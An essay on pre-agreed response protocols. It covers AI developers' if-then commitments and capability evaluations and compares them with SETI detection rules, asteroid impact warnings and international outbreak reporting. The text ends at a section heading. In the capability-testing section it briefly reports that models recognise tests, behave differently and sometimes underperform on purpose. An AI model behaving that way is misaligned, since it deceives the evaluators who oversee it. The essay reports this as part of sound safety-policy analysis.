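# Pre-agreed response protocols for dangerous AI capabilities, and why they fail

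## What is a pre-agreed response protocol, and what would count as keeping it?

A pre-agreed response protocol is a written plan, made before a discovery, for who must do what once somebody makes it. Astronomers have one for detecting a signal from another civilisation. Governments have them for disease outbreaks, and security researchers have customs about whom to tell, and when, after finding a flaw in software. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been writing their own plans for what to do if a model proves capable of something very dangerous. Such plans are easy to write, but following one becomes hard if a discovery is made and the plan blocks something its author badly wants to do.

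### Looking for dangerous capabilities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from the British government. The definition has no fixed level, so the frontier moves as models improve. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK government, 2023) describes a dangerous capability as an ability to cause significant harm, through deliberate misuse or by accident. The usual examples are helping a novice make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems.

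These abilities come from training a model on enormous amounts of data, not from deliberate programming. Some of them surprise developers, often only after release, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. A company that wants to find them sooner has to test for them.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an ideal test for weapons. Testers would give amateurs the model and some basic equipment, tell them to build and release the weapon, and see whether they do better than a group without the model. This test is impossible to run. Testers can approximate it with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but that is slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, most tests were much simpler, such as a set of hard questions about biology. They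 assume that a model that fails the easier task surely cannot do the harder one. Once models start passing these tests, the company can no longer rely on them for reassurance, but it still has no proof of danger.

Break-ins are easier to test directly, because testers can build a fake network and have the model attack it. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute thinks would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended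 target.

Tests of this sort have since become much harder, and models have kept pace. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a network that had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, got through the network in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

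A clear result like that is unusual, and a model's failure at a task is harder to interpret than its success. In April Mythos Preview could not complete the institute's simulation of an industrial control system. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 tries. Better prompting, extra tools or more computing power can all bring out an ability that an earlier test missed. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and in experiments some have underperformed, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, because it may pass by having memorised a similar problem during training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current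 tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

So tests typically leave it in doubt whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their thresholds, and added safeguards as a precaution. The doubt also usually arises inside the company that built the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that developers hold test results and safety records they don't have to publish, and run internal models more capable than the public ones. They add that training a comparable model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost no one can replicate the work independently.

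### The five working parts

A hypothetical company publishes a response protocol in January. In September, three weeks before it plans to start selling a new model, its testers try the model on a simulated copy of a power company's network. Getting from a stolen password to control of the switches takes 30 steps. The model completes 26, though nobody expected it to get past the tenth.

The January text has a *trigger*, the finding that activates the rest of the protocol, which is 20 or more steps in any of ten attempts. The UK government recommended triggers specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether the model had met them. Koessler and colleagues compare three things that a trigger could measure. The computing power used in training is easy to count but is a poor measure of danger. Risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is the right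 quantity, and American aviation rules set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base a decision on, so the workable compromise is to measure capability.

In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, one researcher observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the abstract danger behind it. For example, a developer worried about blackouts might set the red line at 20 steps through a simulated network. A model that completes 26 steps might still fail against a real utility with guards on duty, while one that stalls at step 19 might greatly help a skilled human attacker. The common remedy is to add a buffer by setting the trigger well below the alarming level and accepting some false alarms.

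The next step is to *check* that the finding is real. The invented company has ten working days to do this. A second team rebuilds the network with a different layout, in case the model had memorised a solution, and outside testers repeat the exercise with a bigger computing budget. The important terms at this step are who decides and what the company must do if it is still unsure. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an internal committee and an outside organisation make the final decision about which capabilities they can rule out. The developer must act as if the model has any capability they cannot rule out. Without a rule like that, a company can keep checking for as long as that is more convenient than acting.

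*Notification* means telling a named outside body within a set time. Our company has 72 hours to tell a government institute. The UK government suggested that developers inform the authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before release, once the safeguards are in place. METR's template also lists the chief executive, the auditor and the staff as people to notify. A protocol has to specify whether notice comes before or after the check. Early notice will sometimes be a false alarm, but if the company waits for the check, it alone controls how long everyone else goes without knowing.

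In the meantime, the company takes a *holding action* by postponing the launch, stopping further training and moving the model's weights to a locked-down system. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its refusals.) In Karnofsky's example, a developer that cannot protect such a model should not release it or even store it. Under METR's template, development halts if the developer cannot confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its evaluation.

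Last, the protocol needs a *condition for lifting* the hold. In this example, an outside team must spend four weeks trying to get the model to help with an attack despite its safeguards, and fail. The condition is the easiest part of a protocol to leave vague, which does damage because a pause with no stated end tends to last only until someone senior loses patience. A protocol can also set a condition that nobody knows how to meet. For a model that could cause human extinction, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) raises the possibility of an indefinite pause.

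### Why decide in advance

In AI, such a promise is usually called an if-then commitment. In Karnofsky's formulation, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development until they are. His primer is the fullest early account of the idea, though the idea appeared earlier. He traces the term to Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, who in 2023 called on companies to name the measures they would take if their models reached specific red lines. Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR that year. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic published its own policy on 19 September 2023, according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks of this general type, according to METR's *Common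 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The September meeting shows the purpose of writing the protocol down in January. The people in the room have a launch in three weeks, their bonuses and perhaps their jobs depend on it, and only they have seen the result. Koessler and colleagues describe the problem as motivated reasoning: companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, so somebody should set the standard beforehand.

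An advance commitment also works partly as a schedule. Good security and reliable refusals take months or years to build, so a company has to start before it needs them. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to hire heavily to have the next level of protections ready in time.

A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. This competitive pressure also affects how companies word their promises. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that if one company adopts weaker triggers, others face pressure to match it. An advance promise can help a little, because a company that drops its published limits does some damage to its reputation.

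A pre-agreed protocol is also politically attractive, because people who think the danger is close and people who think it is decades off can sign the same text. The second group expects it to require nothing of them beyond running some tests, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer would accept the burdens of the response.

One objection to deciding early is that the most important risks may be ones that nobody has listed, and a limit set too soon could block useful work. In the interview study, a former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A second objection seems more serious, which is that a company that can no longer argue about how much risk is acceptable still has a motive to cheat by claiming that its risk is low. Koessler and colleagues concede that their own proposal strengthens this incentive. In the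 invented case, the temptation moves from the September meeting to the design of the test.

The case for a promise by a single company is weakest when it comes to competition. If only the company that made the promise can enforce it, a competitor's launch hurts it as much as it would have without the promise. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, wrote that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He and METR, which also helped develop it, both wanted regulation to follow, and both allowed for an escape clause that lets a developer go ahead if others are pressing on regardless.

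### The test

We learn very little from a protocol that nobody has had reason to break. A promise counts as kept under pressure only if it meets four conditions.

The text of a protocol must predate the event it covers. *retroactive if then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical pledge from 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deception. It argues that models have since done that, or nearly so, and that companies should therefore pause now. Whether or not they should pause, no company signed that pledge, so none can have kept or broken it.

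A protocol takes effect only when the conditions stated in its trigger are met. If the trigger covers cases where the developer cannot rule out a capability, genuine doubt is enough. If it covers only confirmed capabilities, a developer that adds safeguards because of doubt deserves credit for being more careful than it promised, but the protocol has not taken effect.

A company should get credit for keeping a protocol only if compliance harmed it, for example through a missed launch, lost revenue, ground given up to a rival, or public embarrassment. Breaking the protocol counts as a failure even if compliance would have done the company little harm.

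A protocol counts as kept only if nobody rewrote its text in between. Applying this condition takes some judgement, because everyone involved expects revisions as the science improves, and METR objects only to rushed or opaque changes. A revision violates the condition if it loosens the relevant term after the author could see the trigger coming, whether from early results or from its own forecasts.

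Five verdicts follow, here applied to the company with the power-network result.

| Verdict | When it applies | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The author did all that it had promised, on time and at real cost | The company misses its launch, tells the government within 72 hours and waits for the outside team to finish |
| Kept in part | The author met some costly duties and skipped or delayed others | It postpones the launch but tells the government only in November |
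| Broken | The trigger was met and the author did not do the main thing it had promised | It launches on schedule |
| Rewritten first | The author loosened the relevant term once the trigger was in sight, then followed the looser version | In August, after early results, it raises the trigger from 20 steps to 28 |
| Never tested | The trigger was not met, or following the text cost nothing | The model stalls at step 9, or the company had no plans to sell it |

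An escape clause that was in the text from the start is part of the promise, so a company that invokes it when its stated conditions are met has not broken the promise. Usually the company has also avoided doing anything difficult, in which case the promise counts as "never tested". The exception is a clause that is itself difficult to use. METR's version would require a developer to tell its staff, its board and the state that its work is no longer safe, and a company that did so would have kept a hard promise. A company that invokes a clause when its conditions are not met has broken the promise.

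Evidence on whether companies keep their protocols is limited. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that there are still few outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks, because most of the frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard audit exists. If the invented company had hidden its September result, an outsider would have seen no announcement that autumn and then a normal launch, and would have recorded the protocol as "never tested".

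## Have astronomers followed their own rules for announcing a discovery?

Astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) look for signs of technology beyond Earth, mostly by pointing radio telescopes at stars and sifting the data for signals that nature does not produce. Their rules for responding to a discovery come from the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), an independent association of spaceflight experts, which adopted them in 1989 and revised them in 2010 and 2026. Nobody has ever confirmed a signal, so nobody has reached the later steps. But several candidates have looked promising for hours or months, and the early steps applied to them.

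### What a discoverer is supposed to do

The IAA's *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) sets out the steps to follow. Anyone who believes they have detected a signal should first check that intelligence is the most plausible explanation, and make no public announcement in the meantime. They should promptly tell every other party to the declaration, so that other observatories can look for the signal, and those parties should also keep quiet until they know whether the evidence is credible. If it is, the discoverer should alert astronomers worldwide and the UN Secretary-General, and then announce the discovery promptly and openly. Nobody should reply to the signal until international consultations have taken place.

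The drafters were mainly worried about false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting `E.T.' Fraud* described these as tempting people who wanted attention, or enthusiasts who would embarrass the whole field, to make premature claims. Nobody seems to have worried much that a discoverer would keep a signal secret.

The 2010 revision simplified the original, which had become outdated according to the SETI League (2010), an amateur search group. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) write in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that the new version kept the core aims and still dealt mainly with radio signals. It also predated most of today's social media. Garrett chairs the IAA's SETI committee, and he and his co-authors drafted the next revision.

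That revision is IAA's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. It covers any observable evidence of alien technology, including laser light, waste heat from enormous structures and physical artefacts. Under it, institutions should now protect their researchers, who may face harassment after an announcement. If a candidate that is already public turns out to be interference, its discoverers should promptly correct the record. Garrett says in IAA's *The International Academy of Astronautics Adopts Updated Declaration of Principles* (2026) that the update responds to deepfakes, automated misinformation and instant global communication, which could turn an unverified claim into confusion or panic.

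The duty to tell other observers is weaker in 2026 than it was in 1989. Discoverers should still work with other investigators and "ideally" get independent observations from more than one organisation, but they no longer have a duty to inform every other party. They don't have to disclose their checks until they have confirmed the discovery, although they may need to speak earlier to dispel rumours. The rules no longer have parties at all. According to Garrett and colleagues, the drafters decided against having signatories and treated the rules as the collective responsibility of the field. It is hard to tell how many astronomers feel that responsibility. According to the Academy's press release, more than 350 people were involved in the update, but Garrett and colleagues report that the drafters invited about that many to comment on a draft and received 30 responses.

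The drafters argued longest about replies. Their October 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 text, and an August 2025 draft offered softer wording. Under the final version, nobody should reply until consultations through the United Nations and similar bodies have finished. The 1989 declaration left the procedure for these consultations to a separate agreement. A draft from the IAA later proposed holding them in the UN's space committee, with all interested states free to take part. The 2026 text again leaves the procedure to a separate agreement, so after 37 years there is still no working way to lift the restriction on replies.

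Neither the 1989 nor the 2026 declaration contains a penalty for breaking it. Cooper (2026) points out in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* that the rules cannot legally forbid anything. Garrett told him that the discoverer will probably be someone studying something else who notices an anomaly. That person may never have read the rules.

### Three signals that looked promising

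In the summer of 1997 the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, detected a narrow-band signal, a kind that only transmitters produce. The institute had been using a 140-foot radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, for only a few weeks. For hours, the signal disappeared whenever the telescope pointed away from the target star and returned whenever it pointed back. A second antenna in Georgia, which the team normally used to verify signals, had been out of service for a few days.

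Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the institute, tells the story in Air & Space's *Aliens on Line 1*. When the star set, some of his colleagues passed the time by reading the protocols. They considered calling a telescope in Europe or Australia to continue the observations, but were not confident enough in the signal. By mid-morning a New York Times reporter had heard about it and called. Shostak told him the team was checking a promising candidate and asked him to call back in three hours. By then a colleague had traced the signal to SOHO, a solar research satellite.

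The team checked first, announced nothing and answered the reporter truthfully. Secrecy lasted less than a day. The team also owed other observatories a warning if its members "believed" they had found something, which is a poor trigger because only they could know whether they did. Shostak concluded that the protocols aren't much use in practice, since any scientist would check a signal anyway and the news will always get out before the checking is done. His point about leaks has held up well, but his claim that any scientist would check looks weaker after what happened with a star called HD 164595.

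On 15 May 2015, a Russian team using the RATAN-600 radio telescope recorded an unusually strong burst from the direction of a sunlike star about 94 light-years away. The team observed the star 39 times and saw the burst once. It told other SETI researchers in late August 2016, more than fifteen months after the burst. One member, Alexander Panov, said in Air & Space's *So You've Heard a Potential Alien Signal* (2016) that they had needed a year to estimate the noise level accurately.

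The news reached the public through a blog post, Centauri Dreams' *An Interesting SETI Candidate in Hercules* (2016), on 27 August. Its author worked from a presentation forwarded by Claudio Maccone, whom the post also lists as a member of the team. Maccone chaired the IAA's SETI committee, the body responsible for the rules. (It is unclear when he first heard about the burst.)

Once other observatories knew about the possible signal, they checked it within days. The SETI Institute turned its Allen Telescope Array on the star on 28 August and by the 30th had covered all the frequencies in the Russian observations without finding anything. Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded $100 million search, used the Green Bank Telescope and searched its archive, also without success. Its researchers added that if such bursts came from space, ordinary sky surveys should detect them often, and they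 don't. On 31 August the Russian observatory announced that nobody had detected the signal they were looking for.

The SETI Institute judged that the long silence went against "both practice and protocol", because one of the first steps is to ask others for confirming observations. I would call this a broken promise if the protocol were clearer about when it applies.

The discoverers apparently doubted that they had found aliens, so they could argue that the duty to tell anyone never applied. Andrew Siemion, who led Breakthrough Listen, had some sympathy for them because ruling out noise takes so much work. He described decisions about when to contact other researchers as "organic".

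Four years later Siemion's own project had a candidate signal. In late October 2020 an undergraduate intern, Shane Smith, found a very narrow signal at 982 megahertz in data that the Parkes telescope in Australia had recorded in April 2019 while observing Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. His mentor posted the plot in the group's Slack channel, and for once nobody could explain the signal. The team named it BLC1, for Breakthrough Listen Candidate 1.

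The Guardian published the story on 18 December. Its source was a Breakthrough Listen scientist, according to a post from the SETI Institute (2020). The team had no paper ready and still had months of analysis to do, and further observations at Parkes had not found the signal again. Team members agreed to speak to reporters but did not oversell the finding. In Scientific American's *Alien Hunters Discover Mysterious Signal from Proxima Centauri*, the executive director of Breakthrough Listen's parent organisation put the chance of a human cause at about 99.9%.

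*The blc1 signal is not alien* describes the analysis, which Sofia Sheikh led. The team first compared the signal with licensed transmitters, aircraft, satellites and events at the observatory, and found no match. It then looked for similar signals and found four on other days, plus dozens at other frequencies during the same observation. All of these appeared even when the telescope pointed away from the star, so BLC1 was almost certainly interference from a transmitter on Earth. Breakthrough Initiatives' *Breakthrough Listen Releases Analysis of Previously Detected Signal* (2021) announced the results, which appeared in two Nature Astronomy papers on 25 October 2021. The team also put the findings online.

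News of the discovery leaked after about eight weeks, but the scientists kept checking it through ten months of public attention. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a promise kept under pressure. The leak also did little visible harm, because the scientists could say straight away that the signal was probably interference. Leaks also end some embargoes on software flaws, where they can do more harm.

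### A rule with a number in it

Astronomers who track asteroids have a much more specific protocol. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a UN-backed collaboration of observatories and orbit modellers. It must issue a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Its coordinating officer, who works at NASA, sends the warning to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs and to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of space agencies that would plan any attempt to deflect the object.

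A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) uses interviews and some 900 emails to reconstruct what followed. Three centres, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency and one in Italy, separately calculated the odds of an impact. On 27 January they agreed that the chance of one on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent its warning on 29 January, the first such warning outside an exercise, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passed it to member states the next day. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the odds at 1.3% and the likely size at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away.

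There were plausible reasons to wait. The specialists expected the odds to fall eventually, and NASA was wary of overdramatising. A new US administration, unfamiliar with the procedures, had taken office a week earlier, and wildfires had forced most of NASA's orbit analysts to evacuate their homes or offices that month. Because a threshold had already been agreed, nobody had to persuade anyone that 1.3% was worth mentioning.

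The network also decided in advance when it would write again. According to IAWN (2025), its steering committee agreed on 4 February to do so if the odds of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or were still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Such a rise is normal even for an asteroid that will miss. As observations narrow the range of possible paths, Earth takes up a larger share of that range, until the range no longer includes Earth and the odds collapse. The odds were below 1% by 21 February. The network kept watching for a few days to make sure, then ended the alert on 24 February with its *Final Notification* (IAWN, 2025), which put the odds at 0.004%.

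Borzych's review found that everyone had followed the applicable agreements. NASA's planetary defence office commissioned the review and had run much of the response, so this finding deserves some caution, though the dates match the network's own notices. The review also reports that the best estimates met the space agencies' forum's threshold for starting to plan a deflection mission, which was an impact within 50 years, odds above 1% and a size above 50 metres. On 5 February the forum decided that specific mission recommendations were premature and that it would reconsider around the end of April. Borzych notes that these thresholds are guidance, not orders, and waiting turned out to be the right decision. Still, the astronomers fully carried out their duty to send a message but postponed the mission planning, which would have taken serious work.

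| Part of the protocol | SETI declaration (2026) | Asteroid warning |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Possible evidence of alien intelligence, with no number | More than a 1% chance of impact, and a size above about 10 metres |
| Check | Independent observations, ideally by several organisations, with no deadline | Three centres calculate the odds separately |
| Notification | After confirmation, the discoverer or their institution tells the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General | IAWN's coordinating officer tells the UN space office and the space agencies' forum |
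| Holding action | No reply | None |
| Condition for lifting | UN-level consultations, with no agreed procedure | A second notice once the odds fall below 1% |

The asteroid warning worked better partly because it had a numerical threshold, a named sender and a named recipient. But neither group of astronomers would have gained by staying silent. A confirmed signal would make its discoverer famous, and the asteroid's odds of impact were on public websites before IAWN wrote to anyone. The asteroid case mostly shows that clear instructions help people send a warning promptly when they are already willing to send one. It is weak evidence that a clear threshold would make an AI company speak up just before a launch.

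The objection is a much weaker excuse for the SETI rules. The Russian team had nothing to sell, yet it kept its signal to itself for over a year, apparently out of caution. A vague duty to tell others can fail even when people have no reason to hide anything, so it is unlikely to work on people with a motive for secrecy.

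## Do states report dangerous outbreaks as they agreed to?

Governments have much stronger reasons than astronomers to keep a discovery quiet. A country that announces a dangerous outbreak can lose flights, tourists and export orders within days, sometimes before anyone knows how bad the disease is. Almost every government has nevertheless accepted a legal duty to report such outbreaks under the International Health Regulations (2005), binding rules that the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted after SARS took them by surprise.

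SARS, a deadly form of pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The older regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report a new disease. WHO's Beijing office heard rumours in February 2003, asked the health ministry, and learned of 305 cases and five deaths. Officials kept hiding cases in Beijing's hospitals until a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists about them in April. Because the older regulations had not covered SARS, the new rules apply to any dangerous event, whatever its cause. They took effect in 2007 and now have 197 parties.

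### How the rules work

A clinic that sees more deaths than usual must pass the information up to regional and then national officials. National officials then have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, according to *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties*, a table of the duties by the health nonprofit Resolve to Save Lives.

*Global Public Health Security* lists the four questions from Annex 2 of the Regulations that states use to assess an event. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. States must always report a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, whatever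 the answers, according to *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally*.

Under the fourth question, a government has a stronger duty to report an outbreak if it expects other countries to bar its travellers.

Annex 2 sets no numerical threshold, unlike the asteroid rule, so officials have to judge what counts as "serious" or "unusual". *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* found that the Annex 2 questions catch most of the events that matter but also many that don't. It recommended accepting the false alarms, because missing a real event is worse. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested how officials use the questions. They sent ten invented events to the responsible offices in 193 countries, and 74% replied. When an expert panel considered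 an event notifiable, typically 82% of the offices agreed. When the panel considered it not notifiable, only about half agreed, and the rest would have reported it anyway. This suggests that officials mostly understand the rule and lean towards reporting, at least in a test where reporting carries no risk of losing tourism.

A state that lacks the information to answer the questions should still keep WHO advised and consult it. This "should" is weaker than the "shall" in the duty to notify, but it means that a state can't use uncertainty as a reason not to contact WHO.

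WHO can act on news stories, rumours and tips from doctors without waiting for the government to report an outbreak, though it must first ask the state to verify them. The state then has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. If it refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO can pass its own information to other countries. This was a large change from the old system, in which a government could delay other countries' response by saying nothing.

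The Regulations also include rules meant to reduce the harm to states that report. WHO generally does not share a notification with other states until it has declared an international emergency, confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders, or concluded that the affected country can't contain it. Other countries may go beyond WHO's advice, but their measures must rest on scientific evidence and must not restrict travel or trade more than a reasonable alternative would. A country that turns travellers or goods away, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measure within three months.

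WHO can ask a government to reconsider such a measure but can't force it to, and it can't fine a state that hides an outbreak. States can take a dispute to arbitration only if they have agreed to it. In practice, governments choose whether to keep each half of the bargain.

### Influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

The rules had their first big test in April 2009, when a new influenza virus appeared in North America. WHO's regional office picked up reports of a respiratory outbreak in the Mexican village of La Gloria and asked Mexico about it on 11 April. Mexico confirmed the outbreak the next day. On 15 April an American laboratory identified the new virus in a patient in California. The United States had found a second case by the time it notified WHO on 18 April. WHO declared an international emergency a week later.

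Mexico and the United States both reported within days, and both faced travel or trade restrictions as a result. Several countries suspended flights from Mexico, and China quarantined healthy Mexican travellers. Russia and China broke their side of the agreement by banning pork from Mexico and parts of the United States, although people don't catch influenza by eating pork. Egypt ordered the slaughter of all its pigs. Mexico and the United States kept their commitment to report under pressure, at least roughly, since the American notice took a little longer than a strict reading of the deadline allows.

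The West African Ebola epidemic began in a Guinean village in December 2013. Doctors there had never seen Ebola, and local officials did not alert the health ministry until 10 March 2014. A French laboratory identified the virus on about 21 March, and Guinea had notified WHO by 23 March. Guinea reported the outbreak quickly once it had a diagnosis, but the virus had already been spreading for almost three months.

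WHO then waited until 8 August to declare an emergency. By then, nearly a thousand people had died. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that senior WHO staff had resisted a declaration in June, partly because it might anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. A government might hesitate to report an outbreak for much the same reasons. When WHO did declare an emergency, nearly a quarter of its members imposed travel bans or other measures that it had not recommended, according to the independent panel that reviewed its response in 2015.

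### Wuhan, December 2019

On 27 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a doctor in Wuhan, told her district's disease control centre about several patients with an unexplained pneumonia. On the 30th the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about it, which leaked online within hours. The commission published a short bulletin on the 31st, when Annex 2 would have been easy to apply.

| Annex 2 question | Known in Wuhan by 31 December 2019 | Answer |
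|---|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | 27 patients had pneumonia, and seven of them were in a serious condition | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Doctors had not found a common cause, many patients had links to one market, and laboratories had detected a coronavirus resembling SARS | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Wuhan had 11 million people, international flights and a holiday rush coming in January, but officials had no proof that people were infecting each other | Probably |
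| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | SARS had led to restrictions in 2003, and Taiwan began inspecting flights from Wuhan on 31 December | Probably |

Two clear answers were enough to require notifying WHO, and a case of SARS had to be reported without asking any of the questions. On 30 December a commercial laboratory told a Wuhan hospital that one patient had SARS. The virus was actually a close relative of the one that causes SARS, but an official who believed the result would have had to notify WHO. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the hospital, warned his former classmates about the result that evening. The police reprimanded him on 3 January for spreading rumours.

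WHO learned of the outbreak before the Chinese government told it. Its China office found the bulletin on the health commission's website on 31 December, and ProMED, an online alert service for infectious disease specialists, had separately circulated the leaked notices. WHO asked China for information on 1 January. China sent it on 3 January, with a count of 44 patients, although the Regulations gave it 24 hours to respond.

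China's central government must have known of the outbreak by 31 December, when it sent experts to Wuhan. If the 48 hours for assessment and the 24 hours for notification both ran from that date, its reply of 3 January came just about on the deadline. By a stricter count, starting from the district report on 27 December, it was several days late. Either way, the delay before the first notice was short, and WHO's own monitoring had made up for most of it.

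What China did over the next two and a half weeks was much worse. A state that has notified WHO must keep sending it timely, accurate and detailed information, including laboratory results. At least three Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by 5 January, but on the 3rd the national health commission had forbidden laboratories to publish findings without permission. Other countries needed the genome to make tests. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, released it on 11 January through an Australian colleague, without official approval. Government laboratories shared theirs the next day, and the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". (A laboratory in Beijing had sent a nearly complete genome to an American database on 28 December. The database never published it because the submission lacked some required information.)

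Wuhan's official count stayed at 41 cases from 11 to 16 January, while the province held its annual political meetings. On the 14th, China's top health official told provincial leaders in a private teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained. The public heard on the 20th that the virus was spreading between people.

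By the test used for the other cases, China only partly met its duty to notify and broke its duty to keep sharing what it knew. The delay probably mattered. *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) estimates from a model that starting control measures one week earlier would have meant about two-thirds fewer cases in China by February. However, earlier notice would not necessarily have led to earlier measures.

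### What happened to countries that reported quickly

When South Africa found the Omicron variant of COVID-19, it knew that reporting a variant could lead other countries to stop flights. Britain had done so within a week of South Africa announcing an earlier variant in December 2020. In November 2021, laboratories in Botswana and South Africa noticed an unfamiliar variant with a very large number of mutations. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November, only a day or two after its scientists had the sequences, and announced it publicly the next day.

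Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries that same evening. The European Union and the United States announced restrictions on 26 November, the day WHO named the variant. Omicron had already left the region. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples from 19 and 23 November. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". The American ban lasted until the end of December, by which time Omicron was causing most new infections in the United States.

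The governments that closed their borders had some justification, because nobody yet knew how dangerous the variant was and a few weeks' delay can be useful. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus outbreak* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) estimated that closing off Wuhan had cut the number of cases reaching other countries by almost 80% for about three weeks. But the measures against southern Africa mostly restricted the countries that had looked hardest for the variant, while flights continued from other countries that already had it.

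Uganda's recent outbreak report, like South Africa's, counts as a commitment kept under pressure. In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare type of Ebola, and Uganda soon announced its own cases. The United States restricted its officials' travel to western Uganda and later suspended entry from the country. Visiting Kampala in June, WHO's director-general called such restrictions unnecessary because Uganda was reporting openly, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026). Uganda had 19 confirmed cases and two deaths when New Vision published *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026).

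The U.S. entry ban on Uganda remained in place in late July, although the country had gone a month without a new case and had finished monitoring all 836 people known to have been exposed. According to Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026), the African Union's public health agency was still urging the United States to lift the ban, arguing that countries which detect outbreaks early and report them openly deserve support.

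Uganda's outbreak officially ended on 27 August, and in October it imposed a travel ban of its own. According to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting to curb Ebola* (2026), Uganda barred anyone with a history of travel to the DRC from transiting after two travellers who had reportedly been there passed through Uganda and then tested positive in Kenya and Nigeria. In November, WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) still advised against any restriction on travel or trade. Uganda had a more specific reason for its ban than most governments do, but even a country that has just suffered from restrictions may impose them when there is an outbreak in a neighbouring country.

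### Concealment or slow clearance?

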